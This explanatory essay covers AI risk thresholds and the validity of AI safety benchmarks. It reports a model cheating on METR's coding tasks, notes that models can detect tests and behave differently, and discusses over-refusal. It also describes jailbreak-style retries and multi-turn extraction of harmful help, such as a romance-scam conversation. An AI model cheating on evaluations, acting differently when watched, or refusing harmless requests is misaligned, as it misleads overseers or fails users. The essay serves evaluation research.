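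The amount of computing used to train a model is easy to measure, and a developer knows it before training begins. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, calls it a screen and not a definition of risk. A developer can design a training run to stay just below a computing limit. More efficient algorithms produce the same abilities with less computing, and extra training that takes little computing can add new ones afterwards. A regulator can use a computing limit to choose which models to examine first, but not to determine which ones are safe.

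California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines "catastrophic risk" more precisely. It is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will "materially contribute to the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model also has to do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
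- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

California's definition of catastrophic risk gives a number for severity but describes the probability only as "foreseeable and material". It also covers only harm from a "single incident", so if a frontier model powered the hypothetical dosing system and killed 1,000 patients a year in separate mistakes, it would not meet the definition. The law doesn't order a company to stop when the risk reaches some level, so the developer decides how much risk is acceptable. Large developers do have to publish a safety framework, including the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and report serious incidents to the state.

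The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A disaster that killed 60 people would meet California's definition but fall far short of OpenAI's. The framework sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, for example by giving novices meaningful help with making a known biological threat. It reaches Critical if it could create new routes. Before OpenAI releases a High model, it must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk. A Critical model needs them during development as well. The framework gives no figure for how much risk may remain.

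Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began from a similar idea. The versions in force before 2026 required stronger protections against misuse and theft for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put those protections in place. It removed that pledge in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

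| Criterion | What sets the limit | Does it state a probability? | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety integrity level 3 | The tolerable accident rate | Yes, failure on 0.01% to 0.1% of demands | The device must meet the target before the plant relies on it |
| EU "systemic risk" | Capabilities and their effects, with a presumption based on computing | No | The developer evaluates, mitigates and reports |
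| California "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Only "foreseeable and material" | The developer publishes its framework and reports incidents |
| OpenAI's High and Critical | Capability | No | The developer adds safeguards before release or during development |
| Anthropic's thresholds | Capability | No | The developer adds safeguards, but since February 2026 no longer promises to pause without them |

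A reasonable argument for Anthropic's change is that if one careful company stops while the rest carry on, the least careful companies may end up with the most advanced models, and the world may be no safer. OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. A chemical plant's permitted risk of explosion, by contrast, does not rise when a nearby plant is more dangerous. Once an AI company's limit depends on its competitors, the public can no longer read it as the amount of risk the company considers acceptable.

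### A classified limit

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a government criterion for frontier models. Two months earlier, a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. The Tom's Hardware article *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* describes the order as a response to Mythos and other increasingly powerful models.

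The order covers only models that the government designates as "covered frontier models". According to the text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the process works as follows:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified process for measuring a model's advanced cyber capabilities and set the threshold for designation.
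2. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development meets the threshold.
3. The director of the NSA makes the determination, in consultation with other officials.
4. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", and works with the government to choose those partners.

An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days, Tom's Hardware reports. The final order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

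The criterion is narrow. A model would not qualify just because it could guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus or was good at deceiving its developer. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order itself does not define "covered frontier model". It also warns of gaps if the criteria are too narrow, if developers decline to take part, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

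Officials finished the resulting framework in August. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft, so the companies subject to the review had seen more of the rules than the public had. The White House had not released the framework by mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covers.

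Some of this secrecy has a good security reason. Hickok (2026) criticizes the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* but acknowledges that a classified benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. Secrecy also makes cheating harder, because a developer that could see the test questions could train a model on the answers, or train it to score just under the threshold.

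Hardly anyone can tell whether the threshold is sensible. Hickok notes that the order requires no unclassified report to Congress and gives no role to the GAO, the congressional auditor. Journalists and researchers cannot get the criteria or the results through freedom of information requests, so they cannot know how officials chose the threshold or whether officials apply it in the same way to every company. By contrast, US government researchers crash cars into walls, share the data with the public and set national standards, according to N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA*, a Spanish-language version of an Associated Press report.

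The order also does not clearly separate the people who write the standard from the people who apply it. The agencies set the threshold, and the director of the NSA makes "such a determination", which could mean setting the threshold or deciding whether a particular model has crossed it. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), reads the order as giving the director a role in both, and proposes adding outside assessors. The Atlantic Council, in *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, wants CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to lead evaluation. CAISI has published little lately, so moving the work there would not by itself make the results public.

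De Mooy suggests a compromise modeled on export controls. For decades, the United States published the encryption key lengths and computer speeds that triggered its export rules but kept its assessment methods secret. She proposes that the government publish the categories of capability that trigger a review, the standard of evidence and the procedure for reaching a decision, but keep the tests classified.

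The comparison is imperfect because anyone can read a key length from a product's design, but "a score of 70 on the classified benchmark" would mean nothing to someone who had not seen the benchmark. The government could still describe the threshold in words, as OpenAI does for its own cyber levels, which refer to such things as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Outsiders could then argue about whether the threshold is in the right place without attackers seeing any of the test questions. The security argument therefore justifies classifying the tests, but not keeping the meaning of the threshold secret or withholding an unclassified framework.

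What happens to a developer that refuses to take part is also unclear. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the review is voluntary in name only. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. The center is an advocacy group that opposes the administration, but OpenAI confirmed the request. These events would give other developers a reason to cooperate, but they do not show that the secret threshold played any part, because both happened before officials had finished the framework.

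### Thresholds without a public decision

Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute think the wrong people are deciding how much risk from AI is acceptable. They follow Starr, who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial nuclear power, and who thought technical experts in a democracy should estimate the risks and leave the decision to people who answer to the public. In the nuclear industry, they argue, elected representatives, regulators and experts settled the limits through broad deliberation, even during an arms race with the Soviet Union. No comparable decision exists for AI, so the companies have set their own limits, and they profit when a model goes on sale.

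Khlaaf and Myers West also argue that these limits fall below the standards of older fields. A safety integrity level specifies a failure rate for a particular device in a particular use. A promise that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" includes neither a rate nor a definition of catastrophe. Aviation regulators approve a specific design against specific requirements and have no general test for vehicles. AI companies, by contrast, test general-purpose models on general tasks and offer the results as evidence for many uses, including military ones. Khlaaf and Myers West think that people justify the lower standard by pointing to a race with China, and that the result could leave American defence systems less secure.

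The argument is convincing where AI replaces part of a system that already has a risk limit. If a company wants an AI model to operate the shut-off valve on the chemical tank, the model should fail no more often than the valve's target allows, because a new controller doesn't make the people living near the tank willing to accept a higher risk of death. Khlaaf and Myers West write mainly about defence and safety-critical systems, and most of their examples are of this kind.

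It is harder to show that the limits for general-purpose chatbots are lower than the older ones, because a limit with no number might permit more or less risk than a nuclear regulator would. The history also doesn't fully support the argument. Starr himself, after working to commercialise nuclear power, recommended an upper limit for it, a risk of death of about 1 in 10,000 per person per year. Khlaaf and Myers West can answer that proposing a number is different from having the authority to impose it. That distinction is important, but under it a company may also reasonably propose a threshold, as long as somebody else can reject it.

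Elected legislatures have also made some of these decisions, passing both the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. The Californian figure of 50 deaths or serious injuries is the sort of public choice that Khlaaf and Myers West want, but neither law limits how probable such a disaster may be. Under Executive Order 14409, public officials make the decision instead of companies, but the public cannot see it, and Starr thought that military organisations in particular gave too much weight to the welfare of the state and too little to individuals.

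The usual defence of capability levels is that nobody can yet estimate failure rates for the worst AI harms. Engineers have watched thousands of valves fail, but there is no similar record of pandemics started with a chatbot's help, and a limit that waited for enough data to calculate a rate would come too late. But an evaluator can test today whether a model can guide a novice through the difficult steps. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI made a version of this argument in 2024. They recommended that companies use risk estimates to help choose capability thresholds, but rely mainly on the thresholds when making decisions, because the estimates are too unreliable.

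A failure rate also means less when someone is trying to cause the failure. A filter that blocks 95% of requests for nerve-agent recipes fails 5% of the time, which is within the range for a level 1 device. But an attacker, unlike a tank with a safety valve, can keep trying until the filter fails. If each attempt were independent, someone who asked 50 times would have a 92% chance of getting through at least once.

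This defence explains why companies use capability levels for rare and deliberate harms, but it doesn't justify the lack of a number for mistakes that happen often enough to count, such as wrong doses from a hospital's chatbot. A company that sets a capability level is also making an unstated judgement about probability. Suppose ten people a year would try to make a pandemic virus, and a model raises each one's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. On average, one would then succeed every 100 years instead of every 10,000. These figures are invented, but a company deciding how much help a model may give novices has to make assumptions about how many will try and how many will succeed. It could publish those assumptions, even as wide ranges, so that others can dispute them.

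The lack of reliable failure rates also doesn't justify letting companies choose the threshold. A legislature that can settle on 50 deaths can, after hearing from experts, bar companies from releasing a model able to guide a novice through making a pandemic virus unless they have shown that its safeguards work.

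## Does the test measure the safety it claims to measure?

OpenAI's High threshold depends on whether a model gives novices meaningful help with a biological threat. No instrument measures this directly, and the same is true of harmlessness, fairness and most other properties in a system card. Evaluators therefore measure a stand-in, such as the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses. Psychologists use the word "construct" for a property that they can only infer, such as personality. A test has construct validity to the degree that its score supports claims about the construct.

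*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) compares measuring height with measuring socioeconomic status. Anyone with a ruler can measure height, and if the ruler is accurate, small errors average out over repeated measurements. Researchers can't measure socioeconomic status directly, so they infer it from income, education or occupation, and each choice brings in assumptions that may be wrong. The paper cites Britain's Universal Credit benefit, where a computer system added up the wages that reached a claimant's account over a rolling month. Somebody who received £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April seemed to earn £2,000 a month, and lost benefit as a result. The pay records and the arithmetic were correct, but the system wrongly counted two monthly paydays as one month's income.

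### From a concept to a score

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) describes four levels between an idea and the number used to measure it. Its example is text that demeans social groups, which would matter to a hospital whose chatbot answers patients' questions.

The hospital starts with a background concept, everything people might mean by "demeaning". It has to narrow this to a systematised concept, an explicit definition that connects the idea to things people can observe. It might decide to look at women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and to define demeaning text by particular patterns of language, such as comparing a group to animals, objects or diseases. The definition must also state how to combine the patterns. The simplest way is to add up the counts, so that calling old people vermin counts the same as calling them furniture.

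The hospital next needs a measurement instrument, meaning everything it uses to get the count, including instructions for the people who read the chatbot's answers and a procedure for totalling their results. The readers could be linguists, who would be good at spotting the patterns, or members of the three groups, who might recognise insults that linguists miss. The hospital also has to choose which answers they read. It can then get a measurement, such as 12 demeaning patterns per 1,000 answers.

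Wallach and colleagues want to keep the definition separate from the test so that more people can debate the definition. A patient can object to a definition that ignores slurs without knowing anything about software, but few patients could find the same omission in a scoring program. They think AI researchers often skip the definition and go straight from the broad idea to a test. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping, describe stereotypes only in general terms, so their crowdworkers had to rely on their own understanding and could disagree about whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype.

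### Checking a score without an answer key

Nobody has a list of right answers, so the hospital cannot compare its score with the true amount of demeaning text and has to collect indirect evidence.

Content evidence is about whether the test covers the important parts of the concept and nothing else. If the hospital shows its list of patterns to disabled patients, they may point out that it omits calling people like them "inspirational". A programmer may find that a bug leaves one pattern out of the total. Either omission would make the chatbot look better than it is.

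Convergent evidence comes from comparing the score with another measure of the same concept. The hospital could train a program to find the same patterns in the same answers. If the program counts 60 where the readers counted 12, at least one of the counts is wrong. If the counts agree, the hospital can be more confident in the counting but not in the definition, since the program and the readers would both miss "inspirational".

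Discriminant evidence comes from comparing the score with a measure of something different. The hospital could score the same answers for negative sentiment. "This infection can kill you" is negative but demeans nobody, while "you people are such an inspiration" is cheerful and may still demean. If the two scores correlate almost perfectly, the hospital's test is probably measuring negative sentiment instead of demeaning language. Demeaning text is often hostile too, so Wallach and colleagues would also be suspicious if the scores didn't correlate at all.

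This evidence applies only to the use for which it was gathered. An employer who borrowed the hospital's test for a chatbot that answers job applicants would have to recheck the test, because people demean job applicants and patients in different ways.

### What reviewers found in existing benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. The papers introducing them gave some evidence of construct validity for 53.4% of the benchmarks, though this could be as little as a suggestion that the design reflected what users want. They defined what was being measured for 78.2%, but the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions contested, including that of "harmlessness". Only 16% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models. The review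 covers benchmarks of all kinds, and just 8.1% of them concern alignment. Its percentages are also imprecise, because two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately.

A contested definition of safety isn't a defect in itself. People disagree about which harms count, and an evaluator who openly chooses a definition lets readers dispute that choice. A benchmark may be valid even if nobody has checked, so *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) goes too far in concluding from the same review that the lack of validity evidence makes many benchmarks largely useless. But a buyer or regulator has little reason to rely on a benchmark until somebody has checked its validity.

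Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026). They caution that their counts show trends and are not precise.

| Feature | Benchmarks | Share of 210 |
|---|---|---|
| Test only predefined, known risks | 170 | 81% |
| Reduce safety mainly or entirely to pass or fail | 166 | 79% |
| Use isolated exchanges of one question and one answer | 143 | 68% |
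| Ground definitions or measures in an established framework, regulation or social standard | 79 | 38% |
| State which risks they leave out | 72 | 34% |
| Distinguish levels of severity | 36 | 17% |
| Distinguish levels of severity and justify them | 14 | 7% |

It makes sense to test for known risks, but a pass does not show that nothing else is wrong, and two-thirds of these benchmarks come with no statement of what they leave out. Yu and colleagues found only two that could reveal an entirely unforeseen kind of failure. In one, researchers had language models write large numbers of new test questions.

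Pass-or-fail scoring ignores severity, so a model that gives 20 rude replies gets the same score as one that gives 20 sets of bomb-making instructions.

Without an established framework, the scores are hard to interpret. Thermometer scales are tied to physical points such as the freezing of water, but toxicity scores have no comparable reference points. So if a model's score falls from 0.48 to 0.23, its users don't necessarily encounter half as much harm.

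### One score for several behaviours

Even a benchmark with a clear subject may not measure a single thing. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined HarmBench, a collection of requests that a model should refuse. HarmBench is one of five benchmarks in HELM Safety, a Stanford University suite that gives each model one overall safety score. Four of the five, including HarmBench, deal with harmful requests. On the other three, almost every model now passes almost every item, with average pass rates between 92% and 94%, so they barely distinguish between models. HarmBench still distinguishes between them, with an average pass rate of 67%.

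Stewart and colleagues had results for 81 models on 398 items. In 199 items the harmful request is direct, in 99 it comes inside a longer scenario, and the other 100 ask the model to reproduce copyrighted text. If a single tendency to refuse harmful requests explains the results, one number for each model and each item's properties, such as its difficulty, should together predict which items the model passes. Examiners use the same reasoning for school maths tests, where a strong pupil gets nearly all the easy questions right and more of the hard ones than a weak pupil.

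The researchers fitted statistical models to 80% of the results and used them to predict the other 20%. The best version that gave each AI model a single number had a prediction error of 0.322, measured by log-loss, where lower is better. The version that gave each AI model three numbers, one for each type of item, had an error of 0.258, and its error was lower in all five random splits of the data.

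The copyright items explain much of this. Whether a model can recite a song depends mostly on what it memorised in training, which has little to do with its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. But even after the researchers removed those items, separate numbers for direct requests and for scenarios gave slightly better predictions than a single number, with an error of 0.278 compared with 0.293.

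Suppose that two models each pass 299 of the 398 items, so both score 75%. One fails all 99 scenarios, so it answers anyone who puts a dangerous request inside a story. The other fails 99 of the copyright items and recites protected text to anyone who asks.

Mixing behaviours can also distort comparisons between companies. Stewart and colleagues found 13 items on which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models passed at different rates even when their overall refusal ability was equal. When the researchers matched the models separately on each type of item, only one such item remained. Most of the 13 differences may therefore come from averaging different behaviours together, although the researchers do not rule out real differences between the developers.

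They concede that a mixed score can still rank models on overall safety, which is enough for some purposes. But anyone who relies on such a ranking accepts the mixture, and a quarter of HarmBench's items test whether a model copies copyrighted text. In the audit, two language models graded the answers, and an answer passed only if both gave it full marks. HarmBench's original grading method might have produced a different pattern.

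### Whether tests of the same thing agree

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) looked for convergent and discriminant evidence on a larger scale. The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and grouped the benchmarks by what their creators claimed they measured. Two benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank the models in roughly the same order. The researchers dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or gave unreliable results because of answer formatting, then compared the rankings from the remaining 48.

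Safety benchmarks in the same group often ranked models differently. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many pairs of rankings had a correlation near or below zero, so a model near the top of one list could be anywhere on another. Desai and colleagues do not take this as proof that the benchmarks are badly built, because a word like "bias" can cover several largely unrelated things. But a developer that reports a single refusal benchmark in a system card may have picked the one its model does best on, and the reader has no way to tell.

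A benchmark's design sometimes affected how models ranked more than its subject did. Rankings for gender bias and racial bias from the same benchmark agreed more closely than rankings for gender bias from different benchmarks. Benchmarks in which a language model grades free-form answers also tended to agree with one another, largely regardless of what they were supposed to measure.

The study found that accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, doesn't separate bias from poor reasoning. In one item, a model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym and is asked which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Across the 53 models, BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. In recent releases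 of commercial models, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result the developer reports.

Tests of refusal and over-refusal did better. Researchers built separate benchmarks for over-refusal, which means turning down harmless requests, because a refusal benchmark cannot detect it. A model that refused everything would get a perfect refusal score but be useless to the hospital, since it would not tell a nurse the maximum dose of paracetamol. Desai and colleagues found that the two kinds of benchmark measure different things, and that models that score well on refusal tend to score badly on over-refusal. A high refusal score may therefore partly reflect general caution, so developers should publish both scores.

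### Safety scores that follow general ability

BBQ is an example of a wider problem that *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tried to measure. If a safety score mostly reflects general ability, a company can raise it just by training a larger model, then present the gain as progress on safety. The paper combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks into one capability score per model, using the weighting that best captured how the models differed. It then calculated how closely the scores on each safety benchmark correlated with the capability scores.

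Scores on some safety benchmarks rose very closely with general capability. The correlation was 82.2% for ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises everyday moral considerations, and 81.2% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether it repeats common misconceptions. These are similar to the 81.5% correlation between the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams. On other benchmarks, more capable models did worse. For example, they were more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear, with a correlation of −66.8% between capability and good behaviour. On BBQ, the correlation was 76.8% for questions where the passage gives the answer and −37.3% for ambiguous ones.

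Those models are now old, but the finding is partly supported by Desai and colleagues' study, in which about half the models came out after October 2024. Rankings on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability rankings than with rankings on other benchmarks in the same group. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, however, the more capable models did worse, so a company could not use those tests to present a larger model as a safer one. OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, fitted its own label much better than any label for general ability. The 2026 reviews by Yu and colleagues and by Stewart and colleagues do not settle the matter, because neither compared safety scores with capability scores. On this evidence, only some safety benchmarks invite safetywashing, so each one needs checking.

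A score that correlates with general ability can still be evidence about harm. If a stronger model gives the hospital's patients fewer wrong doses, they are safer, whatever caused the improvement. But the correlation does weaken the claim that the developer did something specifically for safety, and it means the benchmark adds little to the capability tests. Ren and colleagues define AI safety research as work on goals that are empirically separable from general ability. That definition is sensible for deciding which research to fund, but it doesn't help a hospital decide which chatbot will hurt fewer people.

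### Counting how often people ask

A plain refusal rate treats all dangerous requests as equally common. Yu and colleagues propose a correction:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Prevalence is the share of real queries that fall into a category. The paper illustrates the formula with Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, so the figures show only how the method works. The refusal rates come from the AIR 2024 benchmark and the prevalences from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The paper's printed results for violence and sexual content do not follow from the formula, so the table below gives recalculated values.

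| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Estimated frequency | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.0005 | 0.022 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.00001 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.0014 | 0.049 × 0.0014 ≈ 0.00007 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.806 | 0.0079 | 0.194 × 0.0079 ≈ 0.0015 | 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 0.848 | 0.0593 | 0.152 × 0.0593 ≈ 0.009 | 9,000 |

Recalculating with the formula puts sexual content well ahead of violence and extremism, which had the highest frequency in the printed version. On the benchmark alone, the model fails about seven times as often on sexual content as on self-harm. When the calculation includes how often people ask about each, the ratio rises to about 800.

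The formula leaves out severity, so it doesn't show that sexual content is 800 times as big a problem. A model that doesn't refuse a request for an erotic story may harm nobody, while one that doesn't refuse a request about methods of suicide may contribute to a death. If the second failure does more than about 800 times as much harm as the first, requests about suicide are the bigger problem.

The formula also counts every answer that isn't a refusal as a failure. If a suicidal patient writes to the hospital's chatbot, the best response is probably a kind reply with the number of a crisis line, which the formula would count as a failure. If nobody in the sample asked about nerve agents, their prevalence is zero, so the estimated frequency of failures on such questions is also zero, even for a model that would answer every one. The formula also assumes that the model treats real requests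 as it treats the benchmark's, which needs separate evidence.

Yu and colleagues account for severity in a trial benchmark on American teenagers' mental health. They grade each scenario on a clinical scale and, with experts' help, convert the grades to weights, so that the highest grade counts ten times as much as the lowest nonzero grade. They then combine severity, the quality of the model's answers and an estimate of how many such conversations each product has to estimate the burden of potential harm. For suicide attempts that led to injury, this estimated burden was about 14 times as high for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.

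ChatGPT and Claude gave inadequate answers at the same rate, 12.5%. ChatGPT's burden figure is higher because the researchers assumed that it has about 20 times Claude's share of users. The figure could help a regulator decide which company to examine first, but it doesn't help a parent choose the safer chatbot for one child, which depends on how each model answers. Yu and colleagues warn that the figure does not estimate how many teenagers come to harm.

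### What an imperfect benchmark is good for

Wallach and colleagues report often hearing that current evaluations are flawed but more or less work, and that everyone uses them. They reply that this isn't good enough now that people use AI systems so widely. That is a fair answer to a company that wants to call its model safe because of a score. But benchmarks also have a more modest use that doesn't require measuring "safety".

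Benchmarks take few resources to run and are easy to repeat. Desai and colleagues' whole study, with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, took about 1,050 hours of computing on high-end chips, or six weeks on a single chip. In an uplift study, by contrast, researchers have to recruit, instruct and supervise participants. In Yu and colleagues' review, 89% of the benchmarks use fixed data. Fixed data makes it harder for a benchmark to reveal anything new, but it lets a developer run the same questions on every version of a model and compare the results.

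A developer can use this to catch regressions, where an update breaks something that used to work. Suppose a company retrains the hospital's chatbot to be friendlier, and the share of dangerous requests it refuses drops from 94% to 80%. Even without a theory of harmlessness, the engineers can tell that they should find out what happened before they release the update. Branford and Kraft criticize benchmarks severely, but they include quick error analysis during development among the uses of benchmarks and accept that no better alternative exists so far.

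For this job, a test needs reliability more than validity. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, describes reliability as the stability of scores across repeated measurements. If the hospital's refusal score moves by ten points whenever the grading model changes, the drop from 94% to 80% may mean little. A developer should keep the grader and settings the same across versions, and rerun the old model if either must change.

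Even a benchmark that has become too easy can be useful in this way. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning the top models' scores had bunched together. A buyer can't use such a benchmark to choose between those models, but an engineer can still use it to check an update, because a model that suddenly fails an easy test has probably become worse. The engineer learns much less from an unchanged score. The update may have made the chatbot give in when a patient asks for the fifth time, and a benchmark that asks each question once would not catch that.

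## How far do test results hold outside the test?

A test's predictive validity is how well its scores predict what happens in real use. For example, a hospital choosing a chatbot wants to know how well the developer's past test results predict what the chatbot will tell patients. Even with a sound definition of harm, a test can predict badly because the evaluator asked too few questions or because the model detected the test and behaved differently.

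### What a clean result supports

Suppose an evaluator sends the hospital's chatbot 300 requests for dangerous advice and it refuses them all. Its failure rate may be zero, but a model with a low failure rate could also get through 300 requests without a slip. If the model fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, the evaluator sets this chance to 5% and solves for p:

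(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. A model that fails 1% of the time would pass all 300 trials about one time in 20, so passing them doesn't rule out that rate.

Detecting rare failures takes far larger tests. Bringing the bound down to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials without a failure. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues point out in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of 1 million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%.

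The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, and test prompts often aren't. Suppose the evaluator wrote 30 requests in ten wordings each. If the model treats all ten wordings alike, the test contains only 30 independent trials, and the bound rises to about 10%. More often, the answers to different wordings are only partly alike. Survey statisticians handle this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ measures how alike the answers within a group are, from 0 to 1. With ten wordings and a ρ of 0.5, 300 prompts count as about 55 independent ones, and the bound is about 5.5%. If there are no failures, every answer gets the same score, so the evaluator can't estimate ρ from the results and has to use a value from another test.

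A grader that misses failures also weakens the bound. If it catches only half of them, 300 clean results leave room for a 2% failure rate. Anthropic raised this problem in a paper on safety evaluations published on 13 November 2026. According to Business Standard, an AI judge may pass an answer that contains harmful information because the answer also includes a warning. Redwood Research similarly argues that a clean result on a misalignment test should reassure people only if the test would reliably have caught a misaligned model.

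An accurate average success rate can still mislead if an attacker can retry. If each attempt to get past a safeguard has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting through at least once. After 300 attempts, the chance is about 95%. The rule of three uses the same arithmetic to infer, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is below about 1% when 300 independent attempts all fail.

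Real attempts are seldom independent, so how the failures are spread across requests also matters. A 1% average can come from a model that occasionally fails on any request, so anyone who repeats a request often enough will succeed. It can also come from a model that fails every time on one request in 100. Repeating the other 99 would then achieve nothing, but anyone who found the one that worked could share it. An evaluator can distinguish the two cases by running each prompt many times and reporting the results for each prompt as well as the average.

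### Low scores and disputed scores

A capability test gives a reassuring result when the model fails at the dangerous task, but a small change in elicitation can overturn that result. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* gives an example from an older Google DeepMind model. In its only test of AI research skills, the company first allowed one attempt at each task and reported a score of about 0.15. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

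Whether a model's score on one attempt or its best score over several is more informative depends on the use. A programmer can ask for ten versions of a program, run them all and keep the one that works. Someone growing cells may lose weeks to each failed attempt without learning which instruction was wrong. For a claim that a model cannot do something dangerous, the best score over several attempts is the safer choice whenever an attacker could make that many.

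The same essay concludes that models' reported capabilities are substantially weaker than their true ones, but it notes that the size of the gap is partly guesswork because companies hide most of their elicitation work from outsiders. Developers could narrow the dispute by publishing how a model's score changes as testers make more attempts and use better tools. If the score stops rising, a low score becomes more believable, though a new technique could still raise it later.

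Sometimes a model produces plenty of activity in a test, but the evaluator cannot settle on how to count it. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. The estimate depended on how METR treated the attempts that involved cheating, as the figures in R&D World show.

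| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR did not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work, so discarding the cheating attempts left METR knowing very little. It also removed data from several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative for a strong model.

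The right rule for scoring cheating depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If a company wants to know how much honest work it can hand to the model, it should count cheating as failure. That rule could lead a security agency to underestimate the model, because a model that cheats on a task may have been able to do it properly, and because finding a loophole is itself a skill. But counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. The choice also affects rankings. Sol is behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos under METR's usual rule, but would be far ahead if cheating counted as success. An evaluator who reported a score without stating the rule would mislead almost any reader.

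In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports Anthropic's warning that smaller choices can also change results, such as the order of the answer options or whether a question is multiple-choice or open-ended. The company wants evaluators to document their settings so that others can reproduce the results.

### Longer conversations

Anthropic's November paper also criticises tests that send a single prompt and grade a single reply. People get harmful information out of a model gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth. In one example, the user presents a romance scam as an effort to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question sounds harmless, and only the whole conversation suggests that the user is looking for vulnerable people to cheat.

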